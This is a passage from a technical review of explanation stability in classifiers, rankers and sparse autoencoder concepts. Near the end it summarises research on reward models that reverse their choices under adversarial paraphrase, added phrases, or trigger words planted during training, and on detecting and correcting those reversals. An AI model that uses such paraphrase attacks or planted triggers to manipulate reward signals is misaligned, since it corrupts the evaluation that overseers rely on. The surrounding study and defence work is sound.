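If positions are what counts, ties could explain why the decoders still have low flip rates on long reviews. When a classifier is almost certain, deleting any single word may leave its probability unchanged. Every word then has an importance of zero, and the study breaks ties by choosing the leftmost word. The first word is therefore the top word both before and after the edit, so the explanation looks perfectly stable even though it has no content. Brom and Weigang found many such zeros when a model rounded its probabilities.

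Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out effects of confidence by keeping only the cases where the predicted label stayed the same. The gap remained, at about 0.47 for encoders and 0.075 to 0.133 for decoders. But the most certain predictions are the most likely to keep their label, so this filter retains the cases that cause the problem. A better control would exclude texts whose largest importance is below the noise level and report how many it excluded.

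The encoders may also not have been trained for these tasks. The paper doesn't mention training them, and RoBERTa's label stayed the same in essentially all 10,800 of its cases, even with a fifth of the words missing. A RoBERTa with an untrained final layer could easily give every text the same label, and its word importances would then be little more than noise. Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the BERT test with LIME, which flipped even more often than leave-one-out (0.744 against 0.589). This makes it less likely that leave-one-out caused the flips, but it doesn't show that the encoders were working properly.

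The study is therefore a warning about what can happen, but only weak evidence that decoders are easier to explain. It also covers words in classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues caution that rankings may behave differently.

A stability test for rankers should label the sentences first, so that each sentence keeps its label if it moves. The edits should change wording without deleting content, for example by fixing a typo or replacing "six years" with "6 years". If an edit moves the score by more than the noise, the attribution should change too, so those cases should be counted separately. The results should also include how often the top sentence was tied.

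### Preferences for positions and words

An attribution can be stable because the method favours certain positions or words regardless of the text's meaning. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for this by training BERT and the newer ModernBERT on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so over many sequences an unbiased method should rank the token in each position highest equally often. They measured how far the results departed from this even spread with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1, and pooled the results over ten trained copies of each model.

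The six attribution methods tested, which did not include leave-one-out, all showed some bias. The simplest gradient method was usually the most biased, with distances of 0.39 to 0.53 for position on BERT. LIME, which removes words, had distances of 0.15 to 0.24 on BERT and 0.03 to 0.12 on ModernBERT. ModernBERT tended to show less position bias than BERT but more bias towards particular tokens.

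In a second test, Kamp and colleagues joined three sentences that each described a cause and its effect, put them in all six possible orders, and recorded which sentence contained the word with the highest attribution. If that word is in the same sentence in every order, it should fall in the first, middle and last positions a third of the time each. BERT's attributions slightly favoured the last sentence. On ModernBERT, the distance from an even spread was 0.01 for LIME and 0.11 for a version of SHAP. Both methods were explaining the same models, so at least part of that difference comes from the methods.

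Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal these biases. On one of the random datasets, both were close to zero for every method, including the most biased one.

A practitioner can run the sentence test on a ranker by shuffling a text's sentences and counting where the top one lands. Tie-breaking can also skew this count. In application A, S3 and S4 tie for first place under leave-one-out. Over all 120 orders, choosing the leftmost of the two puts the top sentence in positions one to five 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0% of the time. The nurse ranker ignores sentence order, so this bias towards the front comes entirely from the tie rule. A real ranker might give openings extra weight, in which case the bias would be faithful to the model. Deleting a sentence at the front, and again after moving it to the end, shows whether its effect changes with position.

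### A different ranker

Two good rankers can reach their results in different ways, so their attributions should often differ. Arat and Sefer (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools*, gave language models the same 345 sets of eight news articles to rank. Kendall's tau between each model's order and BM25's was 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.33 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.41 for GPT-5-mini. At larger selection sizes, Llama's top articles repeated each other less than BM25's did, while GPT-5-mini's repeated each other more.

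A small joint encoder and GPT-5.4-mini were both effective on 123 web-search queries, with 69% and 74% of their top three passages relevant. Yet the average overlap between their top threes was only 0.231, or roughly one shared passage out of three. Each query had at least five highly relevant passages, so the two top threes could differ even when every passage in them was relevant.

Arat and Sefer compared rankings, not attributions, and showed each set of articles in only one input order. Some of the disagreement between rankers may therefore reflect different responses to that order. In Frohmann and colleagues' tests, the untrained Qwen3-4B's rankings of the same candidates in different input orders had an average tau of 0.40, about the same as GPT-5-mini's agreement with BM25. The comparison is rough because the tasks and list lengths differ, but it shows why a study of two rankers should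 first measure how well each agrees with itself.

An attribution made for one ranker may not hold for another. Pandian and colleagues found that the consistency of rationales differed across five rankers. When a company updates its ranker, it therefore has to compute the attributions again. Too much stability can also be a bad sign, because a method that highlights the same sentences for two rankers that order the texts very differently may be responding to the text alone.

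### Concept scores under paraphrase

Rewording an application can also change an explanation through its concept scores. Many sparse autoencoders keep only the *k* highest-scoring features for each input and set the rest to zero. Suppose *k* is 2 and application A scores 0.90 on "nursing licence", 0.50 on "relevant experience" and 0.48 on "confident tone". If a paraphrase lowers "relevant experience" to 0.49 and raises "confident tone" to 0.51, "confident tone" takes second place and the experience score is set to zero, even though it had fallen by only 0.01 before the cutoff was applied.

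*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured a feature's *sensitivity*, the probability that it stays active in a paraphrase, given that it was active in the original. In GPT-2, features active on at least half of the inputs almost always stayed active. For rare features, active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, average sensitivity was 0.645 with *k* = 32, 0.591 with *k* = 64 and 0.497 with *k* = 128. The total number of features made little difference. Raising *k* also lowered the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so choosing the version with the lowest error can mean choosing less reliable features.

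Most of the lost features had ranked close to the cut-off. Those just above it disappeared in 94.1% of cases, and those furthest above it in 0.6%. One rare feature fell from 128th place, the last to qualify, to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's meaning.

To fix this, Huang and colleagues changed the autoencoder's training. For each feature active in the original text, they penalized the autoencoder if the feature's score in the paraphrase was not clearly above the scores of the features just below the cut-off. On 1,712 new pairs of texts, the average sensitivity of rare features rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality, but rare features still disappeared almost half of the time. The gain was only 1.7 percentage points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and there was none on Gemma-2-9B.

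The cut-off affects re-projection as well as paraphrase, because deleting one sentence can push an unrelated concept into or out of the top *k*. Recording each concept's score before the cut-off is applied, and how far that score is from the cut-off, would show when this has happened.

Sometimes a rewording changes the model's decision too. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models that reverse their choice between two answers when someone paraphrases both, adds a phrase such as a safety warning, or inserts a trigger word planted during training. In these cases, a changed attribution is correct because the choice has changed.

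In these experiments, GPT-4o kept paraphrasing the words that most affected the score until the choice reversed. The results therefore show that such paraphrases exist, but they don't measure how often ordinary rewording reverses a choice. The added phrases are also not entirely harmless, because "This response may be harmful or misleading" is a reason to mark an answer down.

Sparse autoencoder features made the reversals easy to detect. On pairs of answers about harmful requests, a small classifier distinguished paraphrased pairs from originals with 92% to 95% accuracy using those features, compared with 51% to 56% using the raw activations. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising GPT-4o's style. On the same dataset, a trained correction that adjusts the reward according to the active features restored the right choice for 81% to 100% of the pairs with added phrases but only 21%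 to 65% of the paraphrased ones. It also reversed 2% to 15% of the choices that had been right.

### A retrained concept dictionary

Training a new autoencoder on the same ranker does not change how the ranker scores texts. If the explanation changes anyway, its concepts depend partly on the autoencoder's training run. Park and colleagues' transfer tests mostly concerned other texts and other encoders, so they don't show whether explanations stay the same after retraining the autoencoder.

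Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B from different random starting points, shared only 30% of their features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature pointing in a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in nearly every run, and 10% in almost none.

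The two headline figures aren't directly comparable, because the models and dictionary sizes differ. The matching rule also affects the figures. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a stricter rule that pairs features one to one and requires the pairing to hold in both the encoder and the decoder.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing the unstable features damaged GPT-2's next-word predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments. But a plausible description doesn't show that a feature is stable. On a version of GPT-2 with random weights, few features reappeared between runs, yet automatic descriptions of the features could still score well.

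Choosing a different type of autoencoder can make features more stable. An older design that penalises large feature scores, instead of keeping the top *k*, had less than 1% unstable features, but it rebuilt the activations less accurately. Training several autoencoders and building a new one from the features that recur also improved stability in these experiments, without losing accuracy.

The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. If a ranker's last step is a weighted sum, a group's total contribution can be reproducible even when the split between its members isn't. Suppose deleting a sentence changes the activation by (1, 0), and the ranker's weights are (2, 1). A dictionary with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) assigns 2 points to the first concept and 0 to the second. Another run might learn the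 directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which span the same plane, and assign 1.5 and 0.5 points. The total is 2 points both times, which is also how much the score drops when the sentence is deleted. A report can therefore name the concepts that recur across several runs and give a single total for the rest.
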